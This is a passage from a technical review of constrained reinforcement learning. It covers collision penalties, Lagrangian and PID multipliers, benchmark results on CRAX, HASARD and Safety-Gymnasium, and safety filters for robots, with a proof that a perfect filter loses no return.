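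The crude penalty may be the cause. Cells in the yellow region keep changing whether or not the agent is there, so a penalty for every changed cell applies to both regions. Raising the weight scales the penalty by the same factor in both, so it can't teach the agent to tell them apart.

### Pricing danger before the crash

A designer can also attach the price to the risk of a crash instead of the crash itself. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, did this early, with drones and a radio-controlled car that learned to avoid obstacles from camera images. A neural network takes the current image and a planned sequence of commands and produces a number $f$. The logistic function $L$ then turns $f$ into a probability of collision. The robot compares many possible plans and begins the one with the lowest total penalty, which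 combines a term for the task with this term for collisions:

$$L\!\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\right) \times \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is the penalty weight on collisions. The variance comes from training several copies of the network on different samples of the data and randomly switching off parts of each copy. The copies' predictions tend to differ on scenes unlike those in the data, and the uncertainty weight $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ raises the estimated risk when they do.

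For example, an average $f$ of −3 means a 5% chance of collision. If the copies disagree with a standard deviation of 2 and the uncertainty weight is 1, the planner uses $L(-1)$, or 27%. The penalty also grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down is an easy way to reduce it. The robot starts out slow, learns from gentle collisions, and speeds up as the copies disagree less.

In simulation, a drone had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder. With no uncertainty term, it nearly reached that speed but had fast crashes during training. Raising the uncertainty weight made the crashes fewer and slower, but it also slowed learning, and at large weights the drone never reached the best task performance.

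Raising the plain collision weight did not reduce collisions or significantly affect final task performance, so there was no trade-off between the two. A likely reason is that the weight multiplies the predicted probability of a collision. If the network wrongly predicts a probability near zero, even a tenfold increase in the weight leaves the penalty near zero and does not correct the prediction.

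To test whether the uncertainty term helped merely by making the drone more cautious overall, Kahn and colleagues also replaced it with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and worsened task performance. A constant of 100 made the drone much safer but much worse at the task. Caution helped when it was directed at unfamiliar situations, as it was with the uncertainty term.

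The results on real machines were weaker. A drone with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second crashed substantially less with the uncertainty term, but it took longer to approach that speed and ended short of its best performance. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a poor strategy, or that pessimistic estimates left it "perpetually scared." The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second at a comparable speed, but this comes from only two runs of about 15 minutes each.

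Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, take the idea further, with a reward that contains no crash penalty. They use empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. For a robot with predictable physics, they show that empowerment reduces to the logarithm of a volume $V$, the region the robot can reach within a short time without colliding. A drone hovering in the open has a large $V$. The same drone flying fast at a wall has a small one, because most of its possible paths end in the wall. The new reward multiplies the task reward by this quantity:

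$$r(x) = r_{\text{task}}(x)\,\log\big(c\,V(x)\big)$$

The task reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot nears its target. The logarithm is negative when $V$ is below $1/c$, so a smaller coefficient $c$ makes more places unattractive. In the drone experiments, Daubt and Redder estimated $V$ by simulating 150 control sequences over one second.

Their first test is close to a physical version of the two-route example. A ball can reach its target by a short narrow path or a longer wide one. The agent with the ordinary reward learned to take the narrow path and collided more often, while the agent with the empowerment term took the wide path. In a second test, a drone flew past obstacles on 100 different maps:

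| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 6.56 s |
| Empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| Empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| Empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The ordinary agent also had a reason to avoid collisions, since a collision ended the episode. The safest agent was 16% slower, a loss in task performance that many owners would accept for 17 more successes in 100 flights. The agent with $c = 0.5$ was both safer and faster than the one with $c = 1$, but that may be noise, as Daubt and Redder did no significance tests. Their reward still requires someone to choose $c$, and they did not compare it with other safe methods, so a well-chosen collision penalty might have done as well.

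### One weight for every task

The *CRAX* benchmark includes a plain fixed penalty. Tomilin and colleagues call it PPOCost: PPO with a penalty weight of 1.0 in all 24 settings (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty). It met the budget of 25 in half of them, made up of seven of the eight settings at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. It had the highest return of any safe method only once, on the hardest version of Walker Pathway, where its 4,303 was about twice the next best. Some of the level 1 results show how unevenly the same weight worked:

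| Level 1 task | PPOCost return | PPOCost cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,221 | 1.0 | 2,443 | 12.0 |
| Point Goal | 27.1 | 10.2 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Point Circle | 103.8 | 11.9 | 89.9 | 25.3 |
| Spider Lift | 8.6 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Point Push | 26.9 | 150.8 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

A designer could hardly have predicted this pattern from the size of the rewards. Returns in Humanoid Velocity are in the thousands, so a penalty of 1 per unsafe step looks small there, yet the agent almost never broke the speed limit. In Point Push, where returns are in the tens, the same penalty left the cost at six times the budget.

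The penalty weight was not PPOCost's only problem in Point Push. FOCOPS earned a return of 64.3 there at a cost of 24.4, which is more return for less cost than PPOCost. The FOCOPS policy therefore has the higher penalized return at every possible weight, including PPOCost's own weight of 1.0. Tomilin and colleagues varied the safety settings of five constrained methods on three tasks but did not vary PPOCost's weight, so its results are for an untuned penalty and might improve a good deal with tuning.

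### Choosing a weight and choosing a budget

Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties for two reasons. First, a designer can't translate a safety requirement into the right weight, or check the translation, before training. Too small a weight produces an unsafe agent, and too large a weight may produce one that learns nothing. The SafeLife sweeps and the PPOCost results support this. Second, a weight that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't ensure safety during training. The experiments by Kahn and colleagues partly answer this objection, since their penalty reduced training crashes by starting high and falling as the robot learned. The second objection therefore applies more to constant penalties than to penalties in general.

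Defenders of pricing can reply that somebody must also choose the cost budget, which Ray and colleagues describe as a hyperparameter that a human selects. The designer of a constrained agent must also write the cost function, and mistakes there make the agent unsafe just as mistakes in a reward do. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints therefore only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They answer with the conjecture that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whether a robot is assembling widgets or doodads. But a penalty for hitting people would carry over too, although its weight might not.

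A budget does have the advantage that anyone can check it by counting. An inspector can watch a robot for a day and see whether it spends more than 25 steps per episode in hazards, but can't tell by watching whether 0.07 was the right weight.

On the other hand, a budget also implies a trade-off between unsafe steps and goals. In the two-route example, a budget of 25 implies that avoiding an unsafe step is worth 1/14 of a goal, the slope of the frontier at that point. If the clean route took 20 steps instead of 14, the same budget would imply 1/8 of a goal. A robot that works in both arenas would give up nearly twice as much to avoid an unsafe step in the arena with the longer route, even if the step does exactly the same harm. A company that knows its repair bill per collision can avoid this by putting the bill in the reward. A company with a legal limit on incidents already has its budget,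 and would have to find the matching reward weight by trial and error. The painted circles in Safety Gym have neither a repair bill nor a legal limit, so the budget of 25 is as much a guess as the weight of 1.0.

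## The view that the loss comes from the learning algorithm

On the middle version of Point Push in *CRAX*, FOCOPS earned nearly four times the return of PPO-Lagrangian at almost the same cost. Some researchers think that shortfalls like PPO-Lagrangian's account for much of the return that safe agents lose. The total loss is the sum of the price of the budget and a training gap:

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{free}}) - J_r(\hat{\pi}_d) = \underbrace{J_r(\pi_{\text{free}}) - F(d)}_{\text{price of the budget}} + \underbrace{F(d) - J_r(\hat{\pi}_d)}_{\text{training gap}}$$

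Here $\pi_{\text{free}}$ is the trained unconstrained agent and $\hat{\pi}_d$ is the agent trained with the budget $d$. A better algorithm could close the training gap but could not recover the return lost to the budget itself.

If another agent earns a higher return within the same budget, the training gap is at least the difference between the two returns. Showing that an agent has no gap would require an upper limit on the frontier, the best return possible within the budget, and trained agents can't provide one.

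### How a multiplier overshoots

PPO-Lagrangian alternates between two steps. It trains the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost, and then it measures the average cost and adjusts λ:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

The learning rate η sets how fast λ changes. Because the rule keeps adding up the excess, λ depends on everything the agent has done and may not closely reflect its current behaviour.

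In the two-route example, the right value of the multiplier λ is 1/14, or about 0.071, and the untrained agent has a cost of 400 against a budget of 25. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.0001. Each update adds 0.0375, so λ passes the right value after two updates. But a neural network takes time to change its behaviour. If the agent keeps to the short route for three more updates, λ reaches 0.1875, more than two and a half times the right value.

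The agent then switches to the long route, and its cost drops to 0. λ now falls by only 0.0025 per update, because a cost of 0 is 25 below the budget, while the earlier cost of 400 was 375 above it. λ takes 47 updates to return to 0.071. During that time the agent avoids hazards completely and leaves its budget unused, though it could have used it to reach more goals. It then returns to the short route, and the cycle repeats.

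A budget of zero is worse still, because cost can't be negative and so the updates never lower λ. Kanwar and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. A small value can leave the agent unsafe, and a large one can make it permanently too cautious. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by subtracting a small tolerance from the measured excess, so that λ can fall when the excess is below the tolerance.

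Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a more general remedy in 2020, which they took from control engineering. Many thermostats and cruise controls use a PID controller, which reacts to the present error (the proportional term), to the sum of past errors (the integral term) and to the rate of change (the derivative term). With $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ as the error, the multiplier becomes

$$I_k = \max\{0,\; I_{k-1} + e_k\}$$

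$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\}$$

When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update with learning rate $K_I$. The proportional term depends only on the current gap between cost and its limit, so it is zero when the two are equal. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit.

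In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues set $K_P$ a thousand times as large as $K_I$. For the two routes, that ratio with $K_P$ = 0.001 gives a λ of about 0.38, five times too high, while the cost is 400. But almost none of it accumulates, so when the cost drops to 0, λ drops to 0 at the next update and the agent can use its budget again straight away. A λ of 0 is too low, so the swings continue, but they are much shorter.

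Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this change made training on Safety Gym much more stable. On Doggo Button, the proportional term damped the swings in cost and return. With the integral term alone, a high learning rate produced extreme swings in the multiplier and a lower return, as expected from the two-route example.

### Seven methods on the same tasks

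Researchers have also tried to do without a multiplier of this kind. P3O adds a penalty proportional to any cost above the budget. The *CRAX* version raises the weight on this penalty by 10% whenever the agent is over the limit and lowers it by 10% when it is not. FOCOPS first calculates the best next policy, allowing any action probabilities close to the current ones, and then trains the network to imitate that policy. CRPO has no penalty. Its updates raise reward if the estimated cost is within budget and lower cost if it is not.

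Tomilin and colleagues compared these methods with four other safe methods and unconstrained PPO in the 24 settings of *CRAX*. They counted how often each had the highest return among the agents with a cost below 25, and how often each met that limit:

| Method | Best safe return (of 24 settings) | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 1 | 50% |
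| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté (agent sees its remaining budget) | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but almost never the best. Some of its results look just like those of the overcharged agent in the two-route example. On the middle version of Point Goal, it had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, leaving more than two thirds of its budget unused, while P3O had a return of 64.1 at a cost of 23.4. On the hardest version, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 7.0 and P3O's was 56.0, with both again within budget.

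P3O's 71% makes it look more dangerous than it was. It missed the budget in seven settings, but its cost in those was between 25.2 and 29.0. The strict cut-off also affects the count of wins. On the easiest Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return of any constrained agent, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian was counted as the winner with a return of 34.3.

A policy that goes over budget can still help locate the frontier, because an owner can choose at random between it and a safer policy at the start of each episode. Humanoid Velocity looked like the clearest case of a loss that no algorithm could avoid. PPO-Lagrangian's return there fell from 2,443 to 844 as the speed limit tightened. CRPO's return hardly changed (2,824, 2,953 and 2,846), but it was over budget each time, with a cost of 36.3 at the tightest limit. If the owner ran that CRPO policy in 67.5% of episodes and the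 very cautious PPOCost policy, which earned 887 at a cost of 1.5, in the rest, the average cost would meet the budget of 25 and the average return would be about 2,210.

The frontier at the tightest limit is therefore at least 2,210, and PPO-Lagrangian's training gap was at least 1,366. The standard reward for a simulated humanoid includes a bonus for staying upright, which may explain how a slow agent could earn so much. The speed limit rules out running, but most of the return PPO-Lagrangian lost as the limit tightened seems to be due to poor training.

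### A general setting that mattered more than the safety settings

The *CRAX* ranking used settings that other researchers had tuned for walking tasks with no constraint. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time on three tasks, with three runs each. The most striking result came from varying PPO's clip range, ε, which is not a safety setting. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the algorithm gives no additional credit for moving it further. A smaller ε therefore means smaller policy updates.

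Lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.1 had these effects on return at the easiest level:

| Method | Point Push, 0.3 → 0.1 | Reacher Reach, 0.3 → 0.1 | Point Goal, 0.3 → 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 → 81.2 | 38.0 → 108.7 | 33.9 → 37.2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 31.4 → 81.4 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 34.0 → 37.3 |
| P3O | 34.0 → 82.1 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 34.3 → 37.4 |

Costs on Point Push stayed between 24.6 and 25.9, so the agent was no less safe with the smaller clip range. With the default clip range, PPO-Lagrangian had missed about two thirds of the return it could have earned on that task. In the main comparison, FOCOPS had the best safe return on this task, at 64.3. All three methods in the table exceeded that with the smaller clip range, so the ranking of methods partly reflects which of them suited the default settings.

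The unconstrained agent's return also depends on tuning. PPO earned a return of 64.5 on Point Push at a cost of 228. PPO-Lagrangian earned less than half that return at a clip range of 0.3, but about a quarter more, roughly 81, at 0.1. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so unconstrained PPO must have been far below its own best. Tomilin and colleagues did not retune it, and a tuned version might well earn more than 81. Until someone trains one, it is unknown how much return the agent loses to the cost budget on Point Push.

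These sweeps count against one part of the usual explanation, that swings in the multiplier are the main problem. If they were, the multiplier's learning rate should matter a great deal. Tomilin and colleagues tried rates of 3, 10 and 30. The returns were 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7 on Point Push and almost identical on Point Goal. Across all the methods built on PPO with a multiplier or penalty, safety settings changed return by a factor of 2.5 at most, while cost stayed close to 25 under nearly all settings. At least in these tasks, the multiplier held cost at the budget, but the agent failed to make good use of that budget.

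Another general setting, PPO's optional bonus for choosing varied actions, may help explain why. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned 4.7 with no bonus, 25.3 with the default and 70.1 with four times the default. An agent that tries more things is more likely to find out how to push the box without touching a hazard.

### When cost arrives before skill

Penalizing mistakes early in training can keep a robot from learning its task. A robot that can't yet push a box gets almost no reward for moving, but it does run into hazards. If the penalty weight λ rises quickly, the easiest improvement is to stop moving. The robot then gets no experience of pushing, so it can't learn to earn the reward even if λ later falls back to a reasonable value.

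Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) recorded something close to this in *HASARD*, a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom in which the agent sees only the screen. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items scattered among poisonous ones. They trained PPO with a PID multiplier for 100 million steps and plotted where the agent went at different stages. At first it wandered at random and bumped into walls. Then it learned a greedy strategy that covered the map and earned a high reward at a high cost. As the penalty took effect, the agent limited its movements and became too cautious. Later it ventured out again and finished with a high reward within the cost budget.

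If training had stopped in the cautious phase, the result would have looked like a severe trade-off between reward and safety. This visual record covers one method on one easy level, so it doesn't establish how common the sequence is, but it does show that an agent can pass through a cautious stage during training.

On harder levels, some agents seem to get stuck at very low reward and cost. A fixed penalty worked tolerably on the easiest level of Remedy Rush, where PPOCost earned a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.8. On the next two levels, it earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.03 or less, so the agent collected almost nothing, whether rewarding or harmful.

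The best test of the explanation keeps the task, the budget and the algorithm the same and changes only the order of the lessons. Tomilin and colleagues did this with HASARD's levels. One agent trained on level 3 for 300 million steps, and another spent 100 million steps on each of the three levels:

| Task (level 3) | Direct training: reward (cost) | Level by level: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|
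| Remedy Rush | 6.65 (3.89) | 18.82 (4.90) |
| Collateral Damage | 11.46 (5.29) | 15.32 (5.22) |

Both agents face the same frontier on level 3, so the nearly threefold difference on Remedy Rush must come from learning. The directly trained agent also had the lower cost, as one would expect if it had settled into being too careful. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at moving enemies and must avoid hitting bystanders, the gain was smaller and came with no increase in cost.

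Changing the order of lessons doesn't help on every task. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues tested this approach on four tasks, along with a more direct method that trained an agent on reward alone for half of the available steps, so that it learned the task before it met any penalty, and then switched on the constraint. The second method helped on Walker Pathway, where agents trained with the constraint from the start were overly conservative and left much of the budget unused. Agents trained on reward first used more of it. On Point Goal, neither method helped. On Reacher Reach, the agents that had first learned to ignore cost mostly failed to unlearn it, and all but FOCOPS ended up over budget. Early penalties are evidently only one cause of the training gap, and removing them can teach an agent to ignore cost.

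### Steps that ignore reward

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) fails in a different way. At each update it searches only policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, a measure of how differently the two choose actions, is below a small limit δ. Of those whose estimated cost is within the budget, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

Both estimates are approximations, because they come from data that the current policy collected and CPO assumes that reward and cost change linearly near that policy. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame approximation errors for CPO's weak performance. Kanwar and colleagues checked the same approximations in their own method by comparing predicted changes with actual ones. The cost predictions were accurate, but reward rose more than predicted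 and the policies moved less than predicted, so the steps were smaller than necessary. These errors would slow learning, but they don't explain why an agent would learn nothing useful.

Kanwar and colleagues attribute more of the loss to the recovery step that CPO takes when no nearby policy meets the budget. This step reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. In their example, an agent can enter a room or stay outside. Inside the room, one action is unsafe and the other earns the reward. The best policy always enters and chooses the safe action, but an untrained agent sometimes chooses the unsafe one, so entering adds to its cost. As long as any chance of the unsafe action remains, CPO with a budget of zero never makes the agent more likely to enter. If the agent starts by entering half the time, its final return is at most half of the best safe return, however long it trains.

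Their own method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that any policy within the KL limit can reach. The update is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

with the same limit δ on the distance from the current policy. The safety bias β lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 40 and the best reachable cost is 30, a β of 0.75 requires a cost of 32.5 or less, and the agent may choose the policy with the highest reward among those that achieve it. With β = 1 the method is the same as CPO. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kanwar and colleagues prove that any β below 1 eventually reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

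A neural network needs a cheaper version. SB-TRPO computes one step $\Delta_r$ that increases reward as much as possible and another step $\Delta_c$ that reduces cost as much as possible, and blends them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

The method gives the cost step the smallest weight, μ, that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower cost by 0.75 × 4 = 3, so μ is 5/6. The reward step keeps the remaining weight of 1/6, whereas CPO's recovery step would give it none.

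Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on Safety-Gymnasium, all with a target cost of zero, using five runs of 20 million steps. The navigation tasks were at level 2. They reported the share of episodes with no cost at all, and a "safe reward," which is the average return after setting the return of every other episode to zero. The safe reward appears first in each cell here, with the share of clean episodes in brackets:

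| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.38 (71%) | 1.6 (68%) | 1.4 (66%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (93%) | −1.3 (86%) | −0.73 (82%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.09 (79%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 (86%) | −0.13 (65%) | 1.3 (47%) | 1.2 (45%) |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 (96%) | 0.05 (72%) | 2.2 (34%) | 1.6 (27%) |

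A negative return in Goal means that the robot ended up moving away from its targets. In videos, CPO's agents keep clear of the part of the arena where the goals and hazards are. The training data also support the explanation. On Car Circle, CPO's updates mostly pointed at least 90 degrees away from the direction that would have raised reward, which suggests that CPO spent much of its training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from that direction.

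The target of zero may be responsible for some of this. Kanwar and colleagues also ran several of the older methods with a budget of 15. With a target of zero, C-TRPO, a relative of CPO with the same kind of recovery step, earned a safe reward of −2.2 on Point Goal with 88% clean episodes. With a budget of 15, it earned 1.2 with 66% clean episodes, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 with 68%. Kanwar and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust budgets, since on easier tasks the looser budget made agents much less safe for little or no extra reward. But it also means that a designer who knew the right budget for each task could get much of SB-TRPO's improvement from an older algorithm.

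### Softer limits and varied budgets

Two other proposals try to keep the agent from running into its limit at full speed. Hazra and colleagues object that P3O's penalty switches on only after the agent breaks the limit, which causes abrupt changes in training and overly cautious updates. Their replacement, IP3O, gives a small reward for staying below the limit that fades as the agent gets further inside. If $x$ is the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, the penalty is

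$$\text{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

multiplied by a fixed weight. The slope is 1 at the limit, 0.37 at a distance α inside it, and nearly 0 further in.

Hazra and colleagues state that training reaches the best safe policy whenever the weight is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. That seems too strong. In the two-route example, with a weight of 1/7 (twice the optimal multiplier) and α = 5, the best policy under this penalty has a cost of about 21.5 instead of 25, and its return is lower by a quarter of a goal. That small loss is worth accepting if the penalty makes training more stable, but it is another way a training method can lower return below what the budget allows.

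Moghimi and Ávila Pires train an agent, called UCP, that observes how much of its cost budget is left. Its starting budget varies at random between 0 and 30 during training, so users can choose a budget afterwards without retraining it. UCP penalizes only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so an episode under budget can't offset one that goes over. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, meaning that it learns from stored past experience as well as from the current policy's latest episodes.

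UCP did much better than the earlier methods. On level 1 of Car Goal, the best earlier agents within a cost budget of 25 had returns of 29.1 with a learned model of the environment and 22.1 without one. UCP had a return of 33.3 at a cost of 11.0. It beat the baselines on all 16 navigation tasks that Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried. On level 2 of Car Goal, it had a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2, while SB-TRPO had an ordinary return of 2.1 at a cost of 18. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SB-TRPO's target was zero cost, but the size of the difference suggests that its agent was also far below the frontier.

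Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that UCP's return does not come mainly from its new treatment of the budget. On level 1 of Car Goal, a version with an ordinary multiplier, an ordinary average-cost constraint and no view of the budget earned a return of 36.7 at a cost of 19.2. Its return was higher than the full UCP agent's, but its cost went over 25 in 29% of episodes, compared with 9% for UCP. The ordinary Lagrangian method did very well once it had a stronger learning algorithm and extensive tuning, much as PPO-Lagrangian did on Point Push with a smaller clip range.

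Using an off-policy algorithm does not always recover the lost reward, however. When Tomilin and colleagues added a multiplier to SAC in *CRAX*, the agent earned 4,988 on Humanoid Height, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and so recovered most of the reward that had seemed lost to safety. But it earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, where its costs of 5.4 and 0.4 suggest that it had become too cautious.

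Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested a version of UCP with separate limits for hazards, for touching vases and for moving them. One trained agent, run with different limits on level 2 of Car Goal, gives a rough map of return against cost:

| Limits on hazards, vase contact, vase movement | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 |
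| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 |

The last row has a higher return and a lower cost than the row above it, so the fourth point can't be on the frontier. The strictest setting does even worse. With a different set of limits, the same network earned 5.24 at a total cost of 2.82, which is both a higher return and a lower cost than it got when it was allowed no cost at all. A plot of these scores would show return rising steeply with the budget. At the strict end, much of that rise reflects how badly the network handles strict limits, though a reader could easily mistake it for the return that must be given up for safety.

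### What better training has not recovered

The strongest reply to this view is that, in practice, a designer with a new task doesn't know which algorithm will work, so the loss is real for that designer even if another algorithm would have avoided it. The best agent in each *CRAX* setting shows that better policies exist, but no single algorithm finds them all. FOCOPS did very well with the Point robot and the two-jointed arm, but it earned 877 on the easiest Walker Pathway, where P3O earned 9,137, and 0.4 on the easiest Spider Lift, where P3O earned 16.6. Even P3O, which had the most wins, had the best safe return in only a third of the settings.

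The differences between methods partly support this view. If every method reached the frontier, all of them would score about the same within the budget. The large differences are what one would expect if most methods usually fall short. But the argument only works where at least one method succeeds. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk on its two centre legs. All the methods that stayed within the budget earned 0.1 or less, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136. Perhaps no training method has yet found the right gait, or perhaps the robot can't walk that way at all. Without an upper limit on the frontier, no experiment could refute the claim that a better algorithm might help.

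The improved methods still trade return for safety. Kanwar and colleagues varied β between 0.6 and 0.9 and found that SB-TRPO's agents traded reward for clean episodes along a nearly straight line. In a variant of the method that uses learned value estimates, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 on Car Goal increased the share of clean episodes from 40% to 62% and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Some of this trade-off may also be a training gap, since UCP's scores suggest that results well above that line are possible, but every method so far has had a similar trade-off.

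Better training has also not made agents reliably safe on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO's agents incurred some cost in about a third of their episodes on Point Goal and Car Goal. The safest agent on Car Goal was C-TRPO's, which had stopped attempting the task and earned a safe reward of −1.9, yet it still incurred some cost in 11% of episodes. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this partly to problems that all the methods share. The cost signal in these tasks is 0 until the robot touches something, so the agent learns nothing from a near miss, and estimates from a limited number of episodes are noisy. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment, on top of what the agent has learned.

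## The view that a safety filter need not cost return

A safety filter, which designers can add to a trained agent, replaces actions that it classifies as unsafe. Some researchers argue that the filter need not lower return, because if it blocks only the actions that lead to a crash, every safe policy remains available, including the best one. They attribute any drop in return to a filter that blocks too much or to training that handles its interventions badly. Many others expect a filtered agent to get lower return because the filter restricts its choices and interrupts its learning.

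### The last moment to brake

A crash can become unavoidable well before it happens, which makes a filter hard to build. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on its track. In their experiments, the train chooses once a second whether to accelerate or brake at 4 m/s². At speed $v$ and braking rate $B$ it needs $v^2/2B$ metres to stop, which is 112.5 metres at 30 m/s. A train at that speed with 100 metres of track left will overrun the point whatever it does. The filter therefore has to keep the train in the smaller set of states where its stopping distance fits into the remaining track.

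When the train proposes to accelerate, the filter works out where it would be one second later and whether it could still stop from there. With acceleration $A$, a decision every $T$ seconds and $D$ metres of track left, the test on a level track is

$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \;\le\; D$$

At 30 m/s the train would cover 32 metres in that second and reach 34 m/s, from which it needs 144.5 metres to stop, so the left side is 176.5. The filter therefore lets the train accelerate with 180 metres left but makes it brake with 170. Braking is the fallback action, and it always stops the train in time because the filter never lets the train enter a state from which it could not stop.

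### Why a perfect filter loses nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, turned this idea into a theorem about return. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter, with certainty and not just on average. The safe set Ω* is the largest set of states outside the failures in which the agent can always find an action that keeps it inside the set, whatever chance does. In a state $s$ of this set, the safe actions are those after which every possible next state is still in Ω*:

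$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

A filter is a function φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the robot carries out. Oh and colleagues call it perfect if it meets two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad\quad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition ensures that the filter blocks every unsafe action, and the second ensures that it never changes a safe one. A filter that meets both is therefore the least restrictive one that prevents every failure.

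The agent then trains as if the filter were part of the environment. It proposes an action $a$, and the environment responds to $\phi(s,a)$ with a reward and a next state. The agent needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three parts. First, every episode stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever actions the agent proposes. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. Third, if the trained policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, running it behind the same filter gives a return within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

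The last part has a short proof. Let $V(s)$ be the highest discounted return obtainable from state $s$. It equals the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In the filtered environment this reads

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}$$

while for policies that never fail it reads

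$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}$$

In the first equation, $a$ can be any action, but it matters only through $\phi(s,a)$. By the two conditions, $\phi(s,a)$ takes every value in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and no others, so both equations maximize over the same actions. Since γ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one bounded solution, so the two values agree in every safe state. At deployment, the filtered policy carries out the same actions as in training and earns the same return.

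The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that never fails. That policy may still earn less than the best policy overall, so the theorem is consistent with the subset argument. In the two-route example, a filter that treated hazards as failures would limit the agent to 71.4 goals, slightly below the 73.2 possible with a budget of 25.

The proof assumes that episodes start in the safe set, since no filter can save a train that is already going too fast. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward, the environment's behaviour and the filter do not change over time. The second part needs the algorithm's usual conditions, such as trying every relevant action often enough, to hold with the filter in place. That part does not show how long learning will take.

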